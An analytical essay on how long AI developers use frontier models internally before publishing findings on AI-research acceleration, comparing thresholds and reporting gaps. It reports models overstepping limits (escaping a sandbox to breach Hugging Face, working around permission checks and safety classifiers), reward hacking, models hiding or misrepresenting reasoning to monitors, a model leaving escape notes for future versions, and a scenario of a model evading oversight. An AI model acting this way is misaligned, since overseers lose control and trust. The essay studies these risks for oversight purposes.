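# When AI developers report on AI research capability, and how long they use the models internally first

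## Internal use, release and capability findings

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, use those models to build the next ones. Their researchers have the models write code, run experiments and analyze results before customers have access. All three companies have published policies on catastrophic risk that list capabilities that would call for stronger precautions, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. Each list includes the ability to automate or greatly speed up AI research.

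Many of the listed capabilities become dangerous mainly when outsiders get hold of the model. AI research is different because most of it happens inside the companies, as Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish remarked in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic worries in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that faster AI research could bring on every other listed threat very quickly.

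A finding is a developer's stated conclusion on whether a model has reached one of these levels. Developers usually publish their findings at release, after their own staff have used the model for some time. The measured length of that period depends on which point in the model's life is counted as the start and which of the finding's several dates is counted as the end.

### From training run to general release

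OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) splits a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. During research, staff train, test and use the model inside sandboxes, closed computing environments that limit what it can reach. Internal deployment begins when employees use it for practical work, and external deployment begins when people and organizations more broadly get access. The scheme is clear but coarse. Use by employees can mean a dozen people or several thousand, and outside access can mean a few testing bodies or the whole public, so it helps to divide the stages more finely.

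During a training run, engineers save copies of the model (called snapshots or checkpoints), test them and continue training. A later copy can be weaker at some tasks than an earlier one. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, gives an example in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested an early version of a system code-named Model 3 that was stronger at AI research than Claude Mythos 5.2, the variant Anthropic released on November 9, 2026. A finding about a released model may therefore not apply to the copy that staff had been using.

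Next, a small group of staff may pilot a snapshot on real tasks. They look for faults and compare the model with its predecessor. The developer can keep the model's permissions narrow and withdraw it with little disruption. As more teams join, the pilot can become hard to distinguish from company-wide access.

Once a model is in broad internal use, researchers and engineers across the company use it in their everyday work. It also runs automated agents, in which the model works in a loop with software tools to carry out a long task without a person directing each step. Anthropic described one such task when it announced Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards. A team of agents running an earlier version had moved a critical production service from the programming language Python to Rust. The company says the service now starts about 26 times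 faster (NDTV Profit, *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

METR spent 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October 2026, examining Anthropic's internal data. According to The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's researchers relied on unreleased models whose training had ended between July and October. People still controlled the research and used the models largely as assistants, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. Anthropic's policy already requires the company's risk reports to cover models it deploys for "large-scale, fully autonomous research".

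Partner access gives selected outsiders use of a model. Some are testers, such as the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR, which examined the model underlying Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its release (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). Others are customers with a particular need. Anthropic grants Mythos 5.2, which has looser safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, to organizations that apply through verification programs, while Fable 5.2 is open to everyone. People dispute whether partner access alone counts as public deployment. The answer makes little difference here because both versions came out together. But if a developer gives partners a model that the public cannot use in any form, the model's release date depends on whether partner access counts.

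Developers release a model to the public last, if at all. In its November post, OpenAI named GPT-6.1 Astra among the models it holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. A developer may still use a model internally while withholding it from the public.

### The three dates of a finding

A capability finding requires someone to judge what test scores show, and it has three dates. The first is the day someone makes that judgment, the second is the day people with authority approve it, and the third is the day outsiders can read it.

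Anthropic produces Risk Reports every three to six months, each covering many models. Specialists assess the risks and draft the report, then colleagues and usually trusted outsiders criticize the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate. They pass the approved report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to oversee the company. Anthropic also publishes a version with some passages removed. The report describes the situation as of a coverage date up to 30 days before publication.

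OpenAI staff write a Capabilities Report on whether a model has crossed a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reviews the report and makes a recommendation. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, top leadership can approve or reject that recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI committed to publishing its findings with each frontier model release.

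Developers usually report such findings in a system card, a document on one model's capabilities and safety tests. The card for Claude Mythos Preview covers the tests that Anthropic's scaling policy calls for, as well as cybersecurity, alignment (whether the model behaves as its makers intend) and the model's welfare.

Of the three dates, only publication is necessarily public. OpenAI disclosed more when it assessed its model Astra's cyberattack skills. In August 2026, before Astra's release, the company announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached the level it terms Critical. It stressed that this assessment was preliminary and that it had not yet classified the model, as Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On September 1, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* that the model met the Critical level. If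 OpenAI had published only a single document at release, its August assessment would not have become public.

### The AI research thresholds

Anthropic introduced a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and has rewritten it several times since. Under version 3.4 of its policy, in effect since July 8, 2026, Anthropic's models can reach the threshold in two ways. The first is to be able to fully substitute for all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which the company takes to mean within a factor of five.

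The second route is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. Anthropic must observe, or expect, the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities to double. Automated research or engineering must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff, computing power or general productivity. It must also seem likely that progress will accelerate even more if the trend continues.

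The doubling has to hold against both the rate that Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to research and the fastest rate that it has observed without them over at least three model generations. Suppose that AI tools doubled the pace of research, but other sources of progress slowed so much that the overall pace did not change. Progress would be twice as fast as it would have been without the tools, but no faster than before. Anthropic revised the text in July to specify that such a case does not count, because the trend might continue rather than accelerate. It wants the threshold to capture the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors in a cycle that gains speed, but concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

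The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers had in 2024. It reaches Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generational improvement in models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and sustains that speed for several months. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* in The Free Press Journal.

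The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has two levels for machine-learning research. A model reaches the acceleration level when its use in AI development makes progress substantially faster than historical rates. It reaches the automation level when it can fully automate the work of any team of Google researchers focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable total cost.

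These levels are not equivalent. OpenAI's High level measures help to individual researchers, and a company could reach it with AI progress only slightly faster than before. Anthropic's second route, Google DeepMind's acceleration level and the time-based test for OpenAI's Critical level all concern the pace of progress itself, but the OpenAI test requires a fivefold speed-up and Anthropic's route requires a doubling. A statement that a model falls below the AI research threshold is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which developer's threshold is meant.

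### Why doubled productivity is not doubled progress

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, described the threshold as two years of AI progress in a single year. In April, Anthropic (2026) explained on its policy page that this meant a doubled rate of progress in AI capabilities. The original wording could also be read as a doubling of researchers' productivity.

Anthropic gives an example in a footnote to version 3.4. Suppose that in a baseline year developers use three times as much computing power as the year before, and algorithms become three times as efficient. The effective scale-up is 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one. Because the gains compound, the scale-up is then 9 × 9 = 81 times, not 18.

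By the same numbers, doubling researchers' productivity can fall well short of doubling overall progress. If AI tools double what every researcher gets done and, on a generous assumption, this doubles the rate of algorithmic progress, algorithms become nine times as efficient within the year instead of three. If computing power still grows only threefold, the effective scale-up is 27 times, which on a logarithmic scale is one and a half years of ordinary progress (log 27 / log 9 = 1.5). Two years of progress in one would take a scale-up of 81 times, so algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three years of algorithmic gains in one. Even the generous assumption may fail, since, as Anthropic notes, doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double the rate of progress. Researchers who write code twice as fast may still wait just as long for their experiments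 to finish.

Figures from inside Anthropic support the same conclusion. Staff who used the company's most capable internal model told METR that they were on average around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express. Benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The comparison is rough because the productivity figure comes from informal Slack polls and interviews and describes staff using the newest model, while the benchmark figure covers a whole year in which staff relied on weaker models for much of the time. Even so, the gap is large enough that a productivity survey is a poor stand-in for the quantity in Anthropic's threshold.

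### What developers have concluded

OpenAI placed GPT-5 below its High level for self-improvement in August 2025, and Google DeepMind placed Gemini 3 Pro below its own levels that November. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". It reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5 in July. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic judged on November 9 that Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold either, but called the assessment uncertain; a day later, in an amended prospectus for its stock-market listing, the company announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

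Zinner points out that the two November statements can both be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about the company's direction. Mowshowitz, again writing as thezvi, objects to the first statement because he thinks METR's estimate of the acceleration inside Anthropic rules out a confident negative finding on Mythos 5.2.

An earlier version of the prospectus, from November 2, warned only that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold. If that wording was up to date, Anthropic reached its new conclusion within the following eight days. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so the finding seems to have become public through a document for investors. According to a Swedish-language summary, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), the Financial Times reported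 on November 19 that Anthropic had activated part of the policy.

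## How long models are used internally before a finding is published

The reporting gap is the time between a model's first broad internal use and the publication of a finding about it. The publication date is public, but only the developer knows when its staff began using the model, and it may never disclose that date.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview states that staff received a first early version on February 24, 2026, after a 24-hour review. Anthropic published the card on April 7, 42 days after staff received the model, with the finding that Mythos Preview did not cross the AI research threshold. Anthropic conceded that the model's gains exceeded the earlier trend, attributed this to causes other than AI-accelerated research, and held its conclusion with less confidence than for any previous model. People dispute whether a delay this long complied with Anthropic's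 policy.

The two dates are firm, but choosing a different start or end would change the length of the gap. Staff received an early snapshot in February, but Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in the card on the final snapshot. Counting from the day staff first used the final snapshot would shorten the gap by an unknown amount. The end date is also debatable, because on April 7 Anthropic gave the model only to partner organizations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work. The gap to general release can't be measured because the model has not been generally released.

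### Documented cases

For most other models, the start or end date of the gap is missing or known only to within a range. The maximums and minimums in the table are inferences from the developers' own statements.

| Model | First internal use | Release | Finding on AI research | Reporting gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | About six months before release, counting safety tests | March 2023 | None (it predates the thresholds) | Not applicable |
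| GPT-5 | No firm date | August 2025 | August 2025 | Unknown |
| Claude Mythos Preview | February 24, 2026 | April 7, 2026, to partners only | April 7, 2026 | 42 days |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No firm date | June 9, 2026 | June 9, 2026 | Probably at most 63 days |
| Anthropic's "Model 2" | By July 15, 2026 | None planned | August 14, 2026 | At least 30 days |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Not before June 2026 | September 1, 2026 | September 1, 2026 | At most 92 days |

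Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, mentions "extensive internal use during the pre-release period" but does not date that period where it explains its finding. Anthropic used the model for real work and took its examples of the model's mistakes from a sample of 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version. In one session it describes, a researcher who studies the inner workings of models had Mythos 5 build new tools, run an experiment with them and report the graded results. Anthropic names such everyday use as the most significant factor in its judgment that the model could not replace its researchers. The company therefore spends some of the time between first internal use and publication gathering evidence for its finding.

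The limit of 63 days for Mythos 5 comes from the earlier card. On April 7, Anthropic called Mythos Preview its most capable model to date. Mythos 5 is modestly more capable, so staff probably did not have a version of similar strength by then. This inference is loose because they could already have been using an early snapshot that was weaker than the final model. Some customers also had access before June 9, according to Anthropic's launch post.

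The training data limits how long Anthropic could have used Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 internally before release. The *System Card* (2026) for these models gives June 2026 as the knowledge cutoff, the point at which the model's knowledge of the world ends. Staff cannot have used a version with that knowledge before June 1, 92 days before release. The real gap may have been much shorter, but the internal use was substantial. Through monitoring, Anthropic found a few cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or permission checks, at a rate below one in 10,000 monitored completions, so it must have monitored tens of thousands of completions.

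Anthropic assessed Model 2, an internal model, in its August 2026 Risk Report. The company published the report on August 14, and it covers the period up to July 15, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. If staff were already using Model 2 by July 15, at least 30 days passed between their first use and the report's publication. The date of first use is unknown, so the gap could have been several times longer.

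Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) mentions that OpenAI was already slowing the release of GPT-6 Astra by August 14. That was 18 days before OpenAI published its finding on the model's cyberattack skills. But this shows only that the model existed by then, because a developer can test a model without letting staff work with it.

### Weeks or months

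*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) states that developers use their most capable models internally "for weeks or months" before a possible release. Its three examples support "weeks" better than "months".

Delaney and colleagues use Mythos Preview as their recent example, and its six weeks of internal use are based on Anthropic's own dates. Their example for "months" is GPT-4. OpenAI spent about six months on internal use and safety testing before launching it, but that figure combines practical work with tests, and the model is more than three years old. For GPT-5, they cite three weeks of safety testing by outside contractors as a sign that the period has become shorter. A footnote adds that three weeks is only how long METR had access and that OpenAI may have tested the model internally for longer, so the figure doesn't show when OpenAI's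 staff began to use GPT-5. They also acknowledge in the footnotes that the exact length of internal use is often unknown.

METR's later review of Anthropic offers some further support. If one of the unreleased models that Anthropic's researchers relied on finished training in July, the earliest date METR gave, and was still unreleased when the review ended in late October, the gap was at least about three months. It is unclear from the published account of the review which models, if any, went unreleased for that long. A gap of several months is therefore plausible for recent models, and GPT-4 had a similar one, but the only recent gap in the table with firm start and end dates was six weeks.

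The age of the evidence can add to the delay. In a pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) concluded that the model did not cross the AI research threshold then in force. The company used evidence up to August 20, 2025 and finalized the text 67 days later, on October 26. That is longer than the whole reporting gap for Mythos Preview. Reviews of the draft by METR and an internal team may account for part of the time. Review makes a finding more trustworthy, but a longer review also means the model is older when the finding is published.

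A finding can also come out after the model's release. Anthropic planned to publish its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 shortly after the model's launch. The report concerns whether the model might undermine its developer's work, and the wait for its findings lasted longer than the period of purely internal use.

### How much progress fits into the gap

The length of a gap matters more if AI is speeding up research in the meantime. Suppose AI makes progress *s* times as fast and the gap lasts *g* days. During the gap, the developer makes as much progress as it would have made in *s* × *g* days without AI. The extra progress due to AI is therefore worth (*s* − 1) × *g* days of research without it.

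| Gap | *s* = 1.1 | *s* = 1.5 | *s* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 days | 4.2 extra days | 21 extra days | 42 extra days |
| 180 days | 18 extra days | 90 extra days | 180 extra days |

With a 10% speed-up, less than a week of extra progress took place between the first internal use of Mythos Preview and the publication of the finding. If progress ran at twice the usual rate for six months, that would add six months of progress before outsiders could read a finding.

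Anthropic's statements put *s* below 2 for most of 2026. In June, the company wrote that it had not observed a sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. In August, it said AI had made its AI research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). By this account, the Mythos Preview gap contained fewer than 42 extra days. METR's estimate that benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as before would put the number of extra days at about 38, with a range from 21 to 76, but that estimate includes growth that may have nothing to do with AI assistance.

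The formula attributes all of the speed-up to the gap, which overstates what a missing finding conceals. Without Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff would have continued to use Claude Opus 4.6, which also helped them. Suppose that progress was 1.4 times as fast with the older model as with no model, and 1.5 times as fast with the newer one. Over 42 days the total gain is 21 days, but 16.8 of those would have come from the older model, on which Anthropic had already published a finding, and only 4.2 come from the new one. An outsider can use the 21-day total to judge how far ahead the company has moved, but an earlier finding would have revealed only the additional 4.2 days.

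In another respect, the formula understates the effect because it treats *s* as constant, although a developer may begin to train or use a successor within the gap. If progress is 1.5 times as fast throughout a 180-day gap, the extra progress is 90 days. If a successor enters use after 90 days and raises the factor to 2, the extra progress is 45 + 90 = 135 days. By the time a finding on the older model was published, many staff would have stopped using that model.

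The effects of internal use can also last beyond publication if the model helps build its successor. According to Axios, Anthropic's staff used Mythos 5 and Model 2 heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. If such code and data go into training the next model, the developer keeps the head start it gained from the extra days in the table, even after it publishes the finding.

### Models with no release date

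If a developer publishes findings only when it releases a model, and never releases that model, *g* grows without limit. This could happen with several models from 2026. At *s* = 1.5, each further month of internal use adds about 15 days of extra progress.

On September 28, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public as planned. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in a statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorization, or for how it reported its work to users (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and keeping it from giving up on difficult tasks. GPT-6.1 Astra gave up less readily than earlier models.

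These reasons concern customers. In the remarks CBS News quotes, Jain does not say whether OpenAI's researchers would keep using the model or whether the company would use it to help train later ones. Either use would extend the gap. On November 18, 51 days after the September 28 announcement, OpenAI still named GPT-6.1 Astra among the models it was holding back. If staff used the model throughout that time, the period of internal use was already longer than the Mythos Preview gap, even without counting any earlier use.

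The public has seen the results of practical work by other unreleased models. Axios reporter Mills (2026) writes in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that a mathematician at Anthropic, with help from an unreleased "research" version of Claude, presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of other mathematical proofs, which OpenAI published on October 6. The model was still unreleased when Mills wrote on November 24, at least 49 days after it did the work.

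A model's mathematical results are public evidence of its capability, and they can appear long before its system card. But they do not show how capable the model is at AI research or how much it speeds up its developer's work, because AI research also requires running experiments, judging which ones are worth the computing power, and maintaining large systems.

Model 2 is different because Anthropic assessed it without planning to release it. The company told Axios that it routinely trains and evaluates such exploratory versions. Anthropic's Risk Report describes the model as a "noticeable improvement" for many internal tasks, though a smaller jump than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. The company was less confident in this assessment than in earlier ones, because its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered increases in capability.

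*Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) cites measurements from the document that give different impressions of how large the improvement was. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number, Model 2 was 1.5 points ahead. Mowshowitz equates that with about a month of progress and suspects that this is an underestimate. On a test of whether a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. This lead looks more impressive, and the test is closer to the AI research threshold. But Mythos 5 scored lower than Mythos Preview even though Anthropic ranks it as more capable, so a difference of a few points may not mean much.

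thezvi suggests several legitimate reasons for keeping Model 2 internal. Anthropic may have specialized it for internal tasks, or judged it too dangerous to release, or worried that it would speed up other developers. Whatever the reason, outsiders learned that the model existed, roughly how good it was and that staff relied on it.

### The Axios report on keeping frontier models internal

More than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic told Mills for the November report that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than anything they have released. They said many employees no longer believe the companies can release such models safely. People at both companies have debated whether to stop releasing frontier models and use them only internally. Some want the companies to stop training new models entirely.

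Part of the worry is about reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error and rewards it for passing tests. More capable models get better at collecting the reward without doing what the test was meant to measure, and may bypass safety rules if cheating raises the score. Researchers have also relied on reading the reasoning that models write before answering, but Mills's sources told her that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading account of it for the people who monitor them.

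The sources are anonymous, and "far more powerful" is not a measurement. METR's test of an early Model 3, which was stronger at AI research than the released Mythos 5.2, supports the claim that internal models are ahead, but the size of the lead is unclear. The only published comparison, for Model 2 in August, put the lead at about a month on the broad index. Newer models may be further ahead, but the report has no figures that would show it.

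An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. This addresses the fear that OpenAI will release unsafe models, but not the concern about internal use. Slower releases would lengthen the reporting gap if staff use the models in the meantime and OpenAI publishes its findings only at release.

"Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, adding that the company's responsibility begins in training and extends to how it uses models itself. Anthropic also said it had delayed the initial training of a recent model to allow for more security. Such a delay postpones when staff can start using a model, but it doesn't affect how long outsiders wait for a finding once that use begins.

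An incident in the summer supports Anthropic's statement. CBS News reports that two models OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated environment, gained internet access and breached the company Hugging Face, even though OpenAI had not released the models to customers. Mills counts this among the incidents that unreleased models caused.

### Whether duties tied to release make withholding cheaper

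If a developer has to publish a finding only when it releases a model, it can avoid the duty by not releasing the model. A rule meant to inform the public might then encourage the company to keep its best models for internal use. Withholding a model also saves the work of a release. For Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic produced a card of more than 300 pages, engaged outside testers and built new safeguards.

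Anthropic published a long system card for Mythos Preview without making the model generally available. This apparent counterexample does not show what Anthropic would publish about a model that no outsider could use, because partners did receive Mythos Preview. It is also hard to tell how far the card was voluntary. In the card, Anthropic says it considered documenting the model important despite the lack of general access. But it also quotes its policy, which required a published discussion whenever it released a model significantly more capable than those in its last Risk Report, and it describes Mythos Preview as significantly more capable.

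Model 2 is better evidence on that point. Anthropic assessed it despite having no plan to release it, because the company's Risk Reports cover all its models and appear on a schedule. Withholding the model let Anthropic avoid a separate system card and gave it more time before it had to report. Judged by the schedule alone, a model that enters use just after one report's coverage date may have to wait for the next report. With up to six months between reports and up to 30 days between coverage and publication, the wait could be about 210 days. At *s* = 1.5, that amounts to 105 days of extra progress, compared with 21 for Mythos Preview's 42-day gap.

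OpenAI's published commitment to report findings applies to each frontier release, so it doesn't cover models the company withholds. OpenAI can still choose to publish before a release, as it did with its preliminary assessment of Astra's cyberattack skills.

None of this shows that reporting duties have led a company to withhold a model. Developers have given other reasons: Mythos Preview's cyberattack skills, GPT-6.1 Astra's poor adherence to scope, and the exploratory nature of Model 2. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic states that its scaling policy did not require it to withhold the model. These stated reasons are weak evidence, because a company that wanted to avoid a report would be unlikely to say so. Financial incentives are better evidence, and they favor release. A withheld model brings in no revenue from customers, and writing a system card costs little compared with the income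 from a frontier model. The employees who spoke to Mills feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety, which here means releasing too much.

A model that speeds up AI research might change this calculation, because it is valuable to its developer even without customers. Delaney and colleagues expect that companies may become more reluctant to release such models, since they would also help competitors. The saving on reports would then be a minor additional reason to hold a model back. Anthropic has so far found a way to release a model while limiting how much it helps rivals. It equipped Fable 5 with classifiers that detect requests related to frontier AI development and either block them or pass them to a weaker model. If such safeguards work well enough, a developer can sell the model's other capabilities while keeping the research advantage for itself.

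The Axios report describes a compromise, summarized in Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, in which companies could keep their strongest models internal and sell limited access through products for business, science and mathematics. This would further weaken the financial argument for release, because a developer could earn money from a model it had never released in the ordinary sense. Whether the developer owed the public a finding would depend on whether using such a product counts as having access to the model.

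## The argument that the risk arises before any report

A delay between internal use and publication matters more if a model can do harm in the meantime, and some critics think the danger begins with the first internal use. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, an essay from January 2025, makes the general case. METR thinks that testing a product before sale, as makers of cars and toys do, suits AI badly. The main danger from a car or a toy is to the customer, but a company can endanger the public merely by holding a powerful AI model or using it internally. Testing shortly before release does little to prevent theft of the model, misuse by an employee, or AI agents pursuing goals that nobody intended.

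In July 2026, OpenAI models that the public could not use breached Hugging Face, which supports METR's claim that a model can do harm before release. But the breach is not evidence that AI is accelerating AI research. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, the models were cheating on a test of their hacking skills. They did nothing to improve AI, and if anything the incident slowed research, because OpenAI then paused some of its training.

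METR barely touches on acceleration in the essay. It mentions AI that could automate AI research only once, when it asks for security as strict as that for dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology. Three months later, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, put acceleration at the center. Most of them work at Apollo Research, an organization that studies deceptive behavior in AI systems. Neither group sets out the argument in numbered steps, but together their works yield four premises:

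1. Developers use their models for AI research before they release them. METR and Stix and colleagues both start from internal use, and Stix and colleagues expect research to be its most valuable purpose.
2. The risk of acceleration comes from this internal use, not from public access. This is the claim of Stix and colleagues.
3. The developer reports its finding only at release. METR criticizes companies for building models in secret and announcing them only then. Stix and colleagues doubt that companies assess internal models as thoroughly as released ones.
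4. The safeguards that the finding would call for therefore arrive too late. METR makes this point about theft, misuse and misbehaving agents. Stix and colleagues extend it to acceleration, because a company may replace a model before anyone has finished checking it.

### A company that speeds up its own research unseen

Stix and colleagues imagine a company that builds a model able to automate parts of AI research. They start from an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, so developers need a third of the computing power to reach the same performance. With the new model's help, the gain rises to nine times a year. The company then makes an ordinary year's gain in half a year, since 9^(1/2) = 3.

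They call this a tripling of the rate of progress, but it is a doubling on the logarithmic scale that Anthropic uses for its threshold. A tripling on that scale would make algorithms 27 times as efficient in a year and produce an ordinary year's gain in four months. The scenario has the same numbers as the earlier example in which a year brought one and a half years of overall progress.

In the scenario, the company then uses each improved model to develop the next one, so capability rises in jumps. It has a strong incentive to switch to a better model as soon as one exists, which leaves little time to test the current one. Stix and colleagues worry that outsiders would notice none of this. So far, the public has been able to follow AI progress by using released products, and companies that wanted much better models have usually had to buy a lot of hardware, which is hard to hide. Neither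 sign would appear if the progress came from better software and stayed inside the company. An internal intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI speeds up the next, "may not produce any externally visible warning shots".

The argument includes two possible bad outcomes. In the first, the company loses control of its models. Suppose the staff tell a model to improve AI research and it soon cuts the cost of training to a third. Impressed, they give it more computing power and less supervision. The model then runs into ethics reviews, legal checks and people who want to change its goal. Whenever it quietly gets around one of these obstacles, its results improve and training rewards the evasion. In time the model habitually seeks resources and avoids oversight, and it helps to build its successors. The second outcome can happen even if the models obey. A company, or a few executives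 with private access, gains so large a lead that competitors and regulators can't keep up, and in the extreme case they use the lead to seize political power.

Stix and colleagues present both as hypothetical. There has since been a small sign of the behavior that worries them. Transformer cites a Reuters report that an OpenAI model in internal use left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how agents could escape the company's constraints. Leaving notes is far short of controlling a company's research, but it illustrates how a model in internal use could influence later ones without anyone outside the company knowing.

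### Use of models in AI research before release

Stix and colleagues had little evidence to cite beyond Google, which in 2024 was generating over a quarter of its new code with AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. It also reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that counting lines almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

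These figures do not separate released models from unreleased ones, and by May Anthropic had released several models that could have written much of the code. A smaller piece of evidence from the same document fits the critics' premise better. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams about Claude Mythos Preview. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the model as without any AI. Partners did not have the model yet, so everyone who answered from experience was describing research with an unreleased model. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. Because the comparison is with no AI, the poll also does not show how much Mythos Preview added to what staff could already do with Claude Opus 4.6.

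OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, nine economists (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) take this as a sign that AI has become far more valuable for research. Because the figure is a share of computing rather than a total, it can't exceed 100% and must have started at 1% or less. Cunningham and colleagues think OpenAI probably still spends little on this computing compared with staff and experiments.

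OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives more telling figures. Until June, the company's coding agents ran for fewer total hours than its researchers worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for each day of human work. The median researcher by agent use consumed more than $600 of AI output per day at customer prices, and the top tenth more than $7,000. An hour of agent time is not equivalent to an hour of a researcher's time, and OpenAI does not say how much of the total came from unreleased models. The software developer Willison (2026) noticed that spending per researcher rose sharply in late July and guesses that employees gained access then to GPT-6 Astra, which was still unreleased. The timing fits, but OpenAI has not confirmed the guess, and from August 7 the company allowed Astra to run only in high-security environments.

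Transformer reports that after OpenAI withdrew an unreleased model for misbehaving, an employee known as Roon praised the company for doing so "at expense to internal acceleration". OpenAI later improved its safeguards and put the model back into internal use. Developers do use unreleased models for research, but how much of the work those models do, compared with models the public already has, is unknown.

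### Whether internal use speeds up AI progress

Stix and colleagues have good reason to locate the risk inside the company. A developer's own staff have the training code, unpublished methods and computing power that AI research requires, and most customers have none of these. Internal use is the earliest and fastest source of acceleration, but public access contributes too. Other developers can use a released model in their own research, and the developer can spend what customers pay for it on chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this economic route in their analysis and consider it obvious that it already operates within AI companies, though they expect the larger economic loops to work more slowly than the direct use of AI in research.

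Release matters much more for other dangers, because it can bring in millions of users, some of whom will want help with cybercrime or weapons. METR concedes this in its essay and considers testing before release probably necessary, though not sufficient. The argument about acceleration is no reason for a developer to relax those tests.

How much internal use accelerates progress is harder to determine than where the acceleration occurs. One reason to doubt a large effect is Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If AI speeds up a fraction *p* of the work by a factor *k*, the whole job becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*) times as fast. If coding takes up half of a project and AI makes it ten times as fast, the project runs only about 1.8 times as fast, and even instant coding would only double its speed. Anthropic has run into this limit, because Claude now produces so much code that human review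 has become a bottleneck.

OpenAI expects its overall progress to speed up less than its figures on agent use suggest. Over six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and agents do very little high-level planning. Anthropic's evidence on research judgment is also mixed. Anthropic asked Claude models what to do next at 129 moments in research sessions when a person had gone down a wrong path. Another Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the person had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

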